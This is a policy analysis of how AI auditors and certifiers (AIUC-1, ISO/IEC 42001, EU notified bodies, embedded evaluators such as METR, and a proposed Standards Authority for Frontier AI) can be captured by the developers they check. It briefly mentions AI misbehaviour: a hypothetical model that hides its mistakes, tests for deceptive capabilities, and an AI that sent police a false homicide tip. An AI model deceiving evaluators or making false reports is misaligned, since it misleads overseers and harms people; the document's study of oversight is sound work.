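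AIUC accredits these audit firms itself and also sells the certificates that they help to produce, so it would lose sales if it suspended a busy firm. Sensiba had provisional approval during a witness audit, in which the accreditor watches the auditor at work, and got full accreditation in November 2026 (Sensiba, 2026). Witness audits are a sensible check, and ASI also uses them for forest certifiers.

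Buyers could easily mistake these approvals for outside supervision. BSI advertises that it is a "triple accredited" certifier, and Schellman (2026) describes itself as the first certifier accredited by ANAB, an American accreditor. Both claims are true, but the accreditors examined the firms' work on a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, not their work on AIUC-1.

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint offering with the AICPA, the accountants' association that governs SOC 2 (Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Accountants have long-established rules on independence, which could help, but in 2000 the AICPA's members refused to pay for the Public Oversight Board's special reviews. The joint offering also does not in itself give the AICPA supervision over AIUC.

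### Who advises on the standard

AIUC revises its standard every quarter with advice from academic researchers, the nonprofit research organization MITRE, and a consortium of corporate security leaders. The consortium is the largest of these groups, with more than 60 members in February 2026 and, by Sensiba's later count, more than 250. Many members work for companies that buy agents, such as JPMorgan Chase. Large buyers have reason to want a strict standard because they lose money when a certified agent fails.

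Agent developers also advise AIUC. Dattani says the companies AIUC certifies tell it which new safeguards work well. ElevenLabs contributed to the standard and obtained certification under it. According to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, it also became the first company with an insurance policy based on the standard.

AIUC needs developers' knowledge, but its founders describe all its advisers as giving input, whereas FSC's members vote. A bank's security chief who thinks a revision is too weak can object or resign, but apparently can't vote against it. Customers wrongly denied refunds by an agent also have no obvious representative among the security leaders, who mostly worry about attacks and leaks.

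The quarterly schedule adds to the problem Olson described. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many new ones for voice agents. A developer whose sales depend on the certificate will follow every revision, but a consumer charity that might manage to read one draft every few years probably couldn't read four a year.

AIUC's investors also have ties to developers. Nat Friedman led its first funding round and, as Fortune (2025) reported, then joined Meta's AI division. Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic, also invested. AIUC raised another $40 million in September 2026 (Neely, 2026, in *AIUC $40m*). Moody's large shareholders created the same kind of conflict of interest. Nothing suggests that AIUC has favored agents built on Anthropic's or Meta's models, but its results would be easier to trust if it had to disclose such ties on the certificate.

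### Does insurance keep AIUC honest?

A podcast host who had invested in AIUC asked its founders how they would avoid the credit rating agencies' mistakes. Rune Kvist, one of the founders, answered that Moody's had only its reputation at stake, while AIUC's insurance business would give it a direct financial interest in keeping its standard high.

AIUC designs and sells policies as an agent for established insurers, which pay the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one of them. Dattani explained that AIUC's pay would depend on the insurers' profit from the policies, so large losses would leave AIUC with little or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business.

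The best argument for this arrangement is that the insurer is well informed and has money at risk. It can compare AIUC's test results with the claims it later pays. If agents that passed easily cost as much in claims as those that barely passed, the insurer will want better tests or another partner. Insurers also created Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which Lytton considers a success.

The comparison with UL is imperfect, though. Fire insurers wanted manufacturers to make safer products, but they sold policies to building owners, so their customers were mostly not the companies UL judged. ElevenLabs, by contrast, bought both its certificate and its insurance policy through AIUC. If AIUC refused to certify such a client, it could lose income from both.

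Whether the risk of losses outweighs that income depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. Suppose it earns $100,000 a year from certifying the refund agent, and the agent's weak protection against fraud adds $200,000 a year to the insurer's expected losses. If AIUC bears 10% of the added losses through lower commissions, passing the agent costs it $20,000 a year and earns it $100,000. AIUC would lose money by passing the agent only if it bore more than half of the added losses, or more than 5% if they were $2 million a year.

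Even then, AIUC might not need to fail the agent, because the insurer could charge a higher premium to cover the extra risk. Accurate tests help the insurer set the right premium and help a shop decide whether the agent is good enough to use, but only the shop needs a strict pass mark.

The incentive also disappears when a developer buys a certificate without an insurance policy. Dattani expects nearly every valuable use of AI to need outside testing but only some to need insurance. When AIUC certifies an agent that has no policy, it has only its reputation to lose, much like Moody's. Even a policy would do little for customers whose valid claims the agent refuses, since few would sue over a $40 refund.

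Zack Korman, a security researcher, has argued that doing all these jobs in one company creates conflicts of interest at every step. He seems right about the structure, but some of the conflicts pull in opposite directions. Leniency benefits the certification business but costs the insurance business money, at least when failures are large and visible. Outsiders could judge which incentive is stronger if AIUC published its share of losses and compared claims for agents with different test results. An insurer, which loses money when the first test was wrong, could also pay someone else to retest a sample of certified agents.

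### What happens to a bad result

A developer that passes receives a certificate, a badge and a detailed report. Fin advises buyers to ask for the report, because the badge doesn't show which product AIUC examined or how it performed. Zeltser suggests also asking for the latest quarterly results. Buyers have to get both from the developer, which has little reason to volunteer bad results.

Before AIUC issues a certificate, testers find many faults and developers fix them. This is useful, but an agent that needed five attempts can receive the same certificate as one that passed at once. If a developer withdraws partway through, buyers may never learn that it applied. Bolton and colleagues proposed publishing every credit rating that an issuer paid for. A similar rule for AI certification would address these problems, though some developers might not apply if failures became public.

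Mindgard reports that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for certified agents that fail a later test. Without a published rule, AIUC has to decide case by case whether to suspend a paying client, and the client can plead for more time. A fixed deadline of, say, 30 days would give AIUC's staff a rule to cite in response.

### Certification under ISO and EU rules

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how a company manages its AI. The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk and requires some of them to have a certificate from a notified body. The table compares both with AIUC-1.

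| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | A particular agent | A company's management of AI | A high-risk AI system |
| Who writes the criteria | AIUC, with advisers | International committees of national standards bodies | EU lawmakers, with details from European standards bodies |
| Who chooses and pays the assessor | The developer, though AIUC always runs the tests | The company | The developer |
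| Who supervises the assessor | AIUC | An accreditor, such as ANAB | A national authority |
| Can the assessor help the client prepare? | AIUC can, but audit firms can't | No | No |
| Usual or maximum length of a certificate | One year, with quarterly tests | Three years, with yearly checks | Up to four or five years |

The ISO system separates the roles much better than AIUC does. It also has a standard for certifiers of AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it covers impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability, financing and what auditors have to know about AI. The market started before this standard was published, since ANAB accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024.

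But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wouldn't help a shop much in choosing a refund agent. The auditor checks whether the developer has a sound process for finding and managing risks, but doesn't try to talk the agent into a false refund. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness. The certificate that is more relevant to the shop comes from a company with less separation of jobs and more conflicts of interest.

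Of the three, the AI Act has the strictest rules on independence. A notified body must be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system it assesses. It can't help design the system or offer consulting that would compromise its judgment. If it refuses a certificate, it must inform its national authority and the other notified bodies, which makes it harder for a developer to try one body after another.

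These rules are strict, but many AI systems will fall outside them. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition, whose developers haven't fully followed the official European standards. AI built into products like medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products. An ordinary AI agent that handles refunds probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

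The EU has moved to delay its rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A delay gives notified bodies more time to qualify, and the long queues for medical devices after 2021 suggest they may need it. It also means that for now a developer's choice of assessor is mostly a commercial decision.

In the United States, the largest AI developers have accepted a looser commitment in an accord that the White House released on September 29, 2026. They agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safeguards work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai, Schellman's chief executive,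 would benefit from rules that favored accredited audit firms, but the objection is sound.

### Evaluators inside the frontier developers

The most capable models get a different kind of check, which doesn't lead to a certificate. METR, a nonprofit, tests whether advanced models could do serious harm and whether developers' safeguards would stop them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks.

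Anthropic can't veto reports by METR, an outside evaluator, but it can require narrow redactions. These terms come fairly close to independence, since METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. However, METR has access because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right of access. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

In November 2026 OpenAI described similar agreements with four organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because customers may buy a model before its flaws are reported. If an evaluator finds in March that a model sometimes hides its mistakes but publishes in June, customers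 who buy the model in April won't have seen the finding.

Some redactions are clearly justified, for example when a report would teach readers how to break a safeguard. But an outsider can't tell a necessary redaction from a convenient one. It would help if each report marked where the developer had removed material and the evaluator could say whether the missing material changed its conclusions.

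These evaluators mostly decide for themselves what counts as a bad result, within the scope they have agreed. No accreditor checks METR's work the way ASI checks forest certifiers. OpenAI's use of several evaluators could partly substitute for such checks if their scopes overlapped, because one might notice what another missed.

METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. Its income therefore doesn't depend on a developer's approval, which is an advantage over AIUC and the audit firms. It does depend on donors, who may have their own views about how dangerous AI is. If they favor alarming findings, the resulting bias would be against the industry. That wouldn't be industry capture, but readers would still want to know about it.

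In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), researchers at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of advanced AI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for comparing such checks. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time. At the highest, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive them.

Labels like these would make it harder to pass off a two-week test as a full audit. They would also show buyers how much to trust a favorable report, since even an honest auditor can miss a serious problem when shown only what the developer chooses. An auditor with excellent access can still be lenient, so buyers would also need to know who chose and paid the auditor.

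### Why agents make auditors more dependent

A forest or a factory changes slowly, but a developer may update an agent every two weeks. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of breaking the refund agent's protection against fraud. The chance of at least one such failure is then 41% over a year of 26 updates, compared with 11% over the about six updates between quarterly tests. AIUC's quarterly tests therefore suit agents much better than a certificate that lasts three or four years.

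Frequent testing keeps the tester in almost constant contact with the developer's engineers, and that familiarity may make the tester less strict, as it seemed to do in factory audits. The tester also relies on the developer to report important changes. If a developer replaces the model underneath its agent the day after a quarterly test, nearly three months could pass before anyone outside the company checks the new version.

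Evaluators also depend on developers for access. Anyone can buy a toaster and test it, but a proper audit of an agent requires its code, settings and logs, which only the developer can provide. This affects even evaluators that take no fees. METR has no monetary f to lose in the leniency inequality, but it could lose the access its work depends on. Anthropic has given up the power to veto a report, but it could presumably offer less access next year. METR's agreements with two competing developers give it some protection, because losing one would not end all its work, and a developer that expelled it would attract attention.

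People who can test advanced agents are also scarce, and developers want to hire them. AIUC's founding team includes people who previously worked at Anthropic and METR. Moves between organizations spread useful knowledge, and a certifier that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to find competent staff. But an evaluator who works alongside a developer's employees for a year may well think of them as future colleagues. Compulsory fees and a government supervisor did not prevent this problem at the PCAOB, where some inspectors wanted to work for KPMG.

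## Proposed self-regulatory bodies for frontier AI

METR can examine Anthropic's models from the inside because Anthropic allows it. Several 2026 proposals would assign this kind of examination to a permanent body that oversees every developer of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Most of these proposals copy FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. But FINRA answers to a government agency and has more than 3,200 member firms, while an AI body might have between three and six. The proposed body closest to launching would also have no government supervisor.

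### How the plan lost its supervisor

Thomas proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April 2026. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a similar industry-funded body. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain that developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States.

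Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas says the SEC would supervise the new body, while Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, says a Treasury official would.

Other technology companies then opposed the plan. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

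The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the three companies were holding talks. OpenAI then confirmed the work and said the idea came from Hassabis (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

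Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies haven't said what it could do to a developer that ignored those standards, and they don't appear to have launched it by early December.

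AI developers have also made more voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. In December, several developers also endorsed ten British-backed principles for responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

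The government hasn't withdrawn completely. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent police a false tip about a homicide. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force responded by telling companies that reporting and repairing such incidents was "not optional".

### The rival designs

The table compares the Standards Authority with four other designs. Gadinis, a law professor, uses accounting standards boards instead of FINRA as the model.

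| Design | Who pays | Who decides | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Not announced | Not settled | None planned |
| Thomas | Computing providers, through a levy | A board with an independent majority | Approves rules and the budget, and can veto new board members |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Non-industry sources for standards, industry for shared testing tools | Separate organizations for standards, tools and evaluation | Shares intelligence about threats but doesn't write the tests |
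| Cato Institute | Not specified | Several private bodies, each for one kind of risk | Existing agencies supervise and keep the power to punish |
| Gadinis | A foundation, on the accounting model | Full-time members with no ties to firms | Regulators can veto appointments, on the accounting model |

### When one member is a third of the budget

The average FINRA member supplies about 0.03% of what members pay, so losing one would barely affect FINRA's budget. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If an AI body employed 100 of them and spent another $50 million on everything else, it would need $150 million a year. Three developers splitting that equally would each pay $50 million, so if one left, the body would lose enough money to pay half of its engineers. With six members, each would still supply a sixth of the budget.

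A developer that expects a bad report could therefore seriously damage the body just by hinting that it might not renew its membership. It could do this alone, whereas the firms that refused to pay for the Public Oversight Board's special reviews had to act together.

Compulsory membership would remove most of this leverage, much as Verisign's inability to leave ICANN limits the influence its money gives it. The Standards Authority has no legal power to make companies join, but it could ask its founders to pay in advance. A reserve of $150 million would replace one founder's contribution for three years, long enough to publish an unwelcome finding and look for other funding.

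Nguyen and colleagues suggest contracts that combine several years of funding with access to models, including those the developer uses only internally. A developer then couldn't quietly withdraw funding while maintaining access, or the reverse. This would help an evaluator more in the early years of a contract than in the last, when the developer is deciding whether to renew.

Thomas would fund the body through a levy on computing providers instead of dues from developers. The providers would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI computing, including foreign companies and businesses that run freely available models. If spending on computing came to $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would raise the $150 million. The providers are also a small group, and one of them, Google, develops frontier models. But because the levy would be compulsory, Google couldn't withhold its share to punish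 the body.

A levy still leaves the supervisor with power over the budget. The SEC recently used such power to shrink the body that oversees company auditors. Thomas proposes that Congress set a minimum and a maximum levy as percentages of computing spending. The minimum may matter more, because it would limit how much an unfriendly administration could cut the budget.

Nguyen and colleagues propose the strictest funding rule, under which no money generated by an AI company could influence the standards. Funding that meets this rule may become hard to find. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, a stake worth $100 billion if the company reached a valuation of $2 trillion. Although a grant from that fund would look like charity, the fund would lose value if a strict standard hurt Anthropic. The rule would have to exclude the fund and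 any other donor whose wealth is mostly in AI shares.

Congress could pay instead, although Thomas considers congressional funding unstable. But the rule applies to writing standards, the cheapest part of the work, which takes fewer people and much less computing than testing models. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry pay for shared testing tools.

A pooled assessment fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, is a compromise between dues and outside money. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to expect more honest reports under this arrangement. But hundreds of plants in Gujarat needed audits, and no single plant mattered much to an auditor's income. If only three developers paid into the fund, evaluators would know that one developer leaving could mean less work for all of them. Contributions would have to be fixed for several years, and someone other than the contributors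 would have to appoint the administrator. Otherwise the developers would still be choosing their evaluators indirectly.

### Elections with three voters

Thomas wants developers to elect the industry members of the board, because a firm with its own guaranteed seat could more easily push rules that hurt its rivals. Elections work at FINRA, where thousands of firms vote, but with three firms, any two can agree on candidates and fill every industry seat.

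Cumulative voting would help the third firm, but with only three firms it would not make governors appeal to more than one company, as Thomas wants. Suppose there are three seats, and each firm has three votes that it can give to a single candidate. Each of the three firms can be sure of electing its own candidate, so the board is back to one seat per firm. With six firms, none can be sure of a seat alone, but any two can win one together, so governors would have to appeal to more than one company.

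Thomas accepts that each founder may need its own seat at first, and would have the law require elections once membership passes a certain number. If only three companies can afford to build frontier models, membership might never reach that number.

The main protection in this design is the independent majority. Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than industry and staggered terms of more than four years. Only the board could remove a member. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, so that developers respect the independent governors.

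Requiring both independent and industry governors to approve new board members would give a small industry a lot of power. Suppose the board has five independent governors and three from industry, one for each developer. Two of the industry governors could reject any candidate. If two independent seats fell vacant and they kept rejecting candidates, each side would have three votes. Letting departing governors stay until someone replaces them would prevent this.

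Developers could still keep strict candidates off the board by rejecting known critics until someone milder was nominated. They couldn't choose the replacement themselves, because a nominating committee with an independent majority would select the candidates. The rule would therefore help developers exclude critics more than it would help them appoint allies, and I would expect a board of cautious people.

 

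The accounting boards that Gadinis admires avoid these problems because firms have no votes. Accountants' professional bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, and Gadinis says it was a club for a quarter of a century. The SEC refused to recognize the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board replaced it. The new board's full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes.

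This structure works equally well with three developers or 3,000, but it deals only with the standard. The United States had a similar accounting board when Enron collapsed, and Congress still had to replace the body that oversaw auditors. Frontier AI would also need a board to set rules for audits, such as what evidence an auditor must collect and which clients it must turn down. Some of this work has begun. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a project called Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. Common criteria would make audits easier to compare, but developers who help write them can also influence what auditors look for.

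### Too important to expel

When FINRA expels a firm, the firm's customers can go to thousands of others. An AI body that suspended one of three leading developers would disrupt every business that relied on that developer's models. Developers know this, so they may not take the threat of suspension seriously.

Thomas would let the SRO impose lighter penalties, such as extra tests or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and suspensions to the supervisor. The Cato Institute goes further. It would let private bodies recommend that a model lose its certification, but a federal agency would either make any decision to suspend or exclude a developer or review it before it took effect. Both approaches also fit better within the constitutional limits on private regulators. The Standards Authority, as planned, would have no agency to make or review such decisions.

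Thomas expects rivalry to encourage enforcement, because a rule costs some developers more than others and at least one of them should usually want the body to enforce it. That seems plausible for a single rule. Over many rules, though, a developer that demands an investigation of a rival can expect the rival to do the same in return, and both may decide to leave each other alone. Olson's argument implies that three firms could keep such an understanding much more easily than 3,000 could.

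Self-regulation is possible with a small membership, as the American nuclear industry's institute shows. But a government regulator backed that institute, and the Standards Authority's founders would face no federal equivalent.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, compete with the models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell. A standards body run by those three companies could therefore weaken their rivals by making compliance expensive. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend 25%.

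According to 李, the Standards Authority would set the criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round, but the Authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They would then face rules their competitors had written without them. Some people in the industry already fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry.

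Thomas would let the government supervisor, not the SRO, decide who has to join, because existing members would want to set the criteria to suit themselves. At first, the threshold would be training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Thomas admits that this measures the scale of training, not what a model can do. A developer with unusually efficient methods could build a dangerous model and stay below the threshold, so the supervisor would need to use its power to designate developers individually.

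Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules without voting on them. Thomas argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for American AI or help test hacking tools, and this argument is hard to dispute. Companies that deploy open-weight models would answer to the supervisor and have no part in the SRO. These companies would have to pay for safety tests, but the supervisor could test popular models at public expense and keep a list of those it had cleared.

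This protects open-weight models from a hostile vote by their competitors. It doesn't give their users a voice, and a supervisor short of technical staff might copy the self-regulatory organization's rules. Publishing what each rule is expected to cost small developers before approving it would at least make unfair rules easier to spot.

The Cato Institute proposes separate self-regulatory bodies for different types of risk. A body for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would decide which models count as frontier and set minimum requirements. The developer of a model built only for biology could then skip the cyber tests.

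If industry paid, dividing the work among several new bodies would still leave each one dependent on the same few large developers. The Cato Institute also wants evaluators to compete, which could let developers shop for a lenient one again. It recognizes this danger and suggests that evaluators audit each other and that the government publish how well they perform. Those measures would work best if someone other than the developer chose the evaluator.

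A body that certified agents, rather than frontier models, could have many more members, because thousands of companies can build agents on a few underlying models. That would make its budget and elections much easier to protect from capture. It would still need the few developers of those models to tell it when a model had changed.

### Experts with ties

李 lists several people whom the Standards Authority's working group has discussed as scientific advisers, including Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group hadn't contacted everyone on its list, so it's possible that neither will end up with a role.

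Barnes and Christiano both have obvious expertise, but Barnes could be advising on how to certify evaluators while running one, and Christiano could be advising on standards for a company closely tied to the foundation. They could resign from those positions or stay out of certain decisions. If the body excluded everyone with such ties, it might have very few qualified people left.

Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with stable careers and scholarships for people who agree to work in it. Conflict-of-interest rules would discourage evaluators from treating the job as a step toward employment at a developer. Training enough evaluators would take years. In the meantime, Thomas would borrow developers' employees for the committees that draft rules but have permanent staff do the testing. Thomas also suggests licensing the safety officers who approve evaluations inside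 each company. An officer who signed a false report could lose the license, which would also hurt their prospects at other employers.

Secrecy makes these conflicts harder to police. Nguyen and colleagues point out that testing a frontier model can produce information valuable to foreign spies. They suggest publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer, and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence behind a public rating, but they could compare the rating with what the model later did.

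### Licensed verifiers in California

California has tried to regulate AI auditors without creating a self-regulatory organization. An early version of SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against injury lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify. Certifiers would have audited their own independence.

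Protection from lawsuits would have given developers a strong reason to look for a certificate that was easy to get. The state could have revoked a certifier's status if a model it approved did significant harm, which would have given certifiers a reason to be strict. But people injured by a certified model could have lost their claims even if the certifier had been careless.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Hiring one is voluntary, and in a lawsuit an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

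A developer can pay its verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops the developer from paying only for a pass, but the developer can still hire a different verifier the next year. A more useful rule requires verifiers to report any changes in their funding each year, and to describe and justify anything they remove from the documents.

In a letter opposing SB 813, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed amendments that had removed a proposed state commission and state safety standards. It also complained that the bill doesn't require verifiers to have experience or accreditation. Its members might prefer no audits at all, but a state-approved verifier with no track record would indeed be a poor guide for buyers. OpenAI is listed as a member, yet Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the company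 supported SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405.

AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors can't carry out audits needed to comply with state law. According to CalMatters, AB 1405 also bars auditors from discussing or accepting a job with a client during an audit, and from taking on a client if other ties would compromise their judgment. The ban on job talks would be less effective against an auditor who waited until the report was finished to negotiate with the developer.

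### Public rules behind private bodies

Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat of government enforcement makes the self-regulatory organization stricter. That threat would be weaker for a body with no supervisor, although the October warning on incidents suggests that the federal government could still step in.

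Pressure from states is more immediate. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in July requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. That requirement still applies if a developer leaves a voluntary body.

The Standards Authority plans to certify auditors, and its founders presumably want states to accept those certificates. If so, Illinois would have leverage over them, as the SEC had over the accountants' professional association. Illinois could refuse to recognize any auditor the Authority certified until the founders gave up control of the Authority's board and budget.
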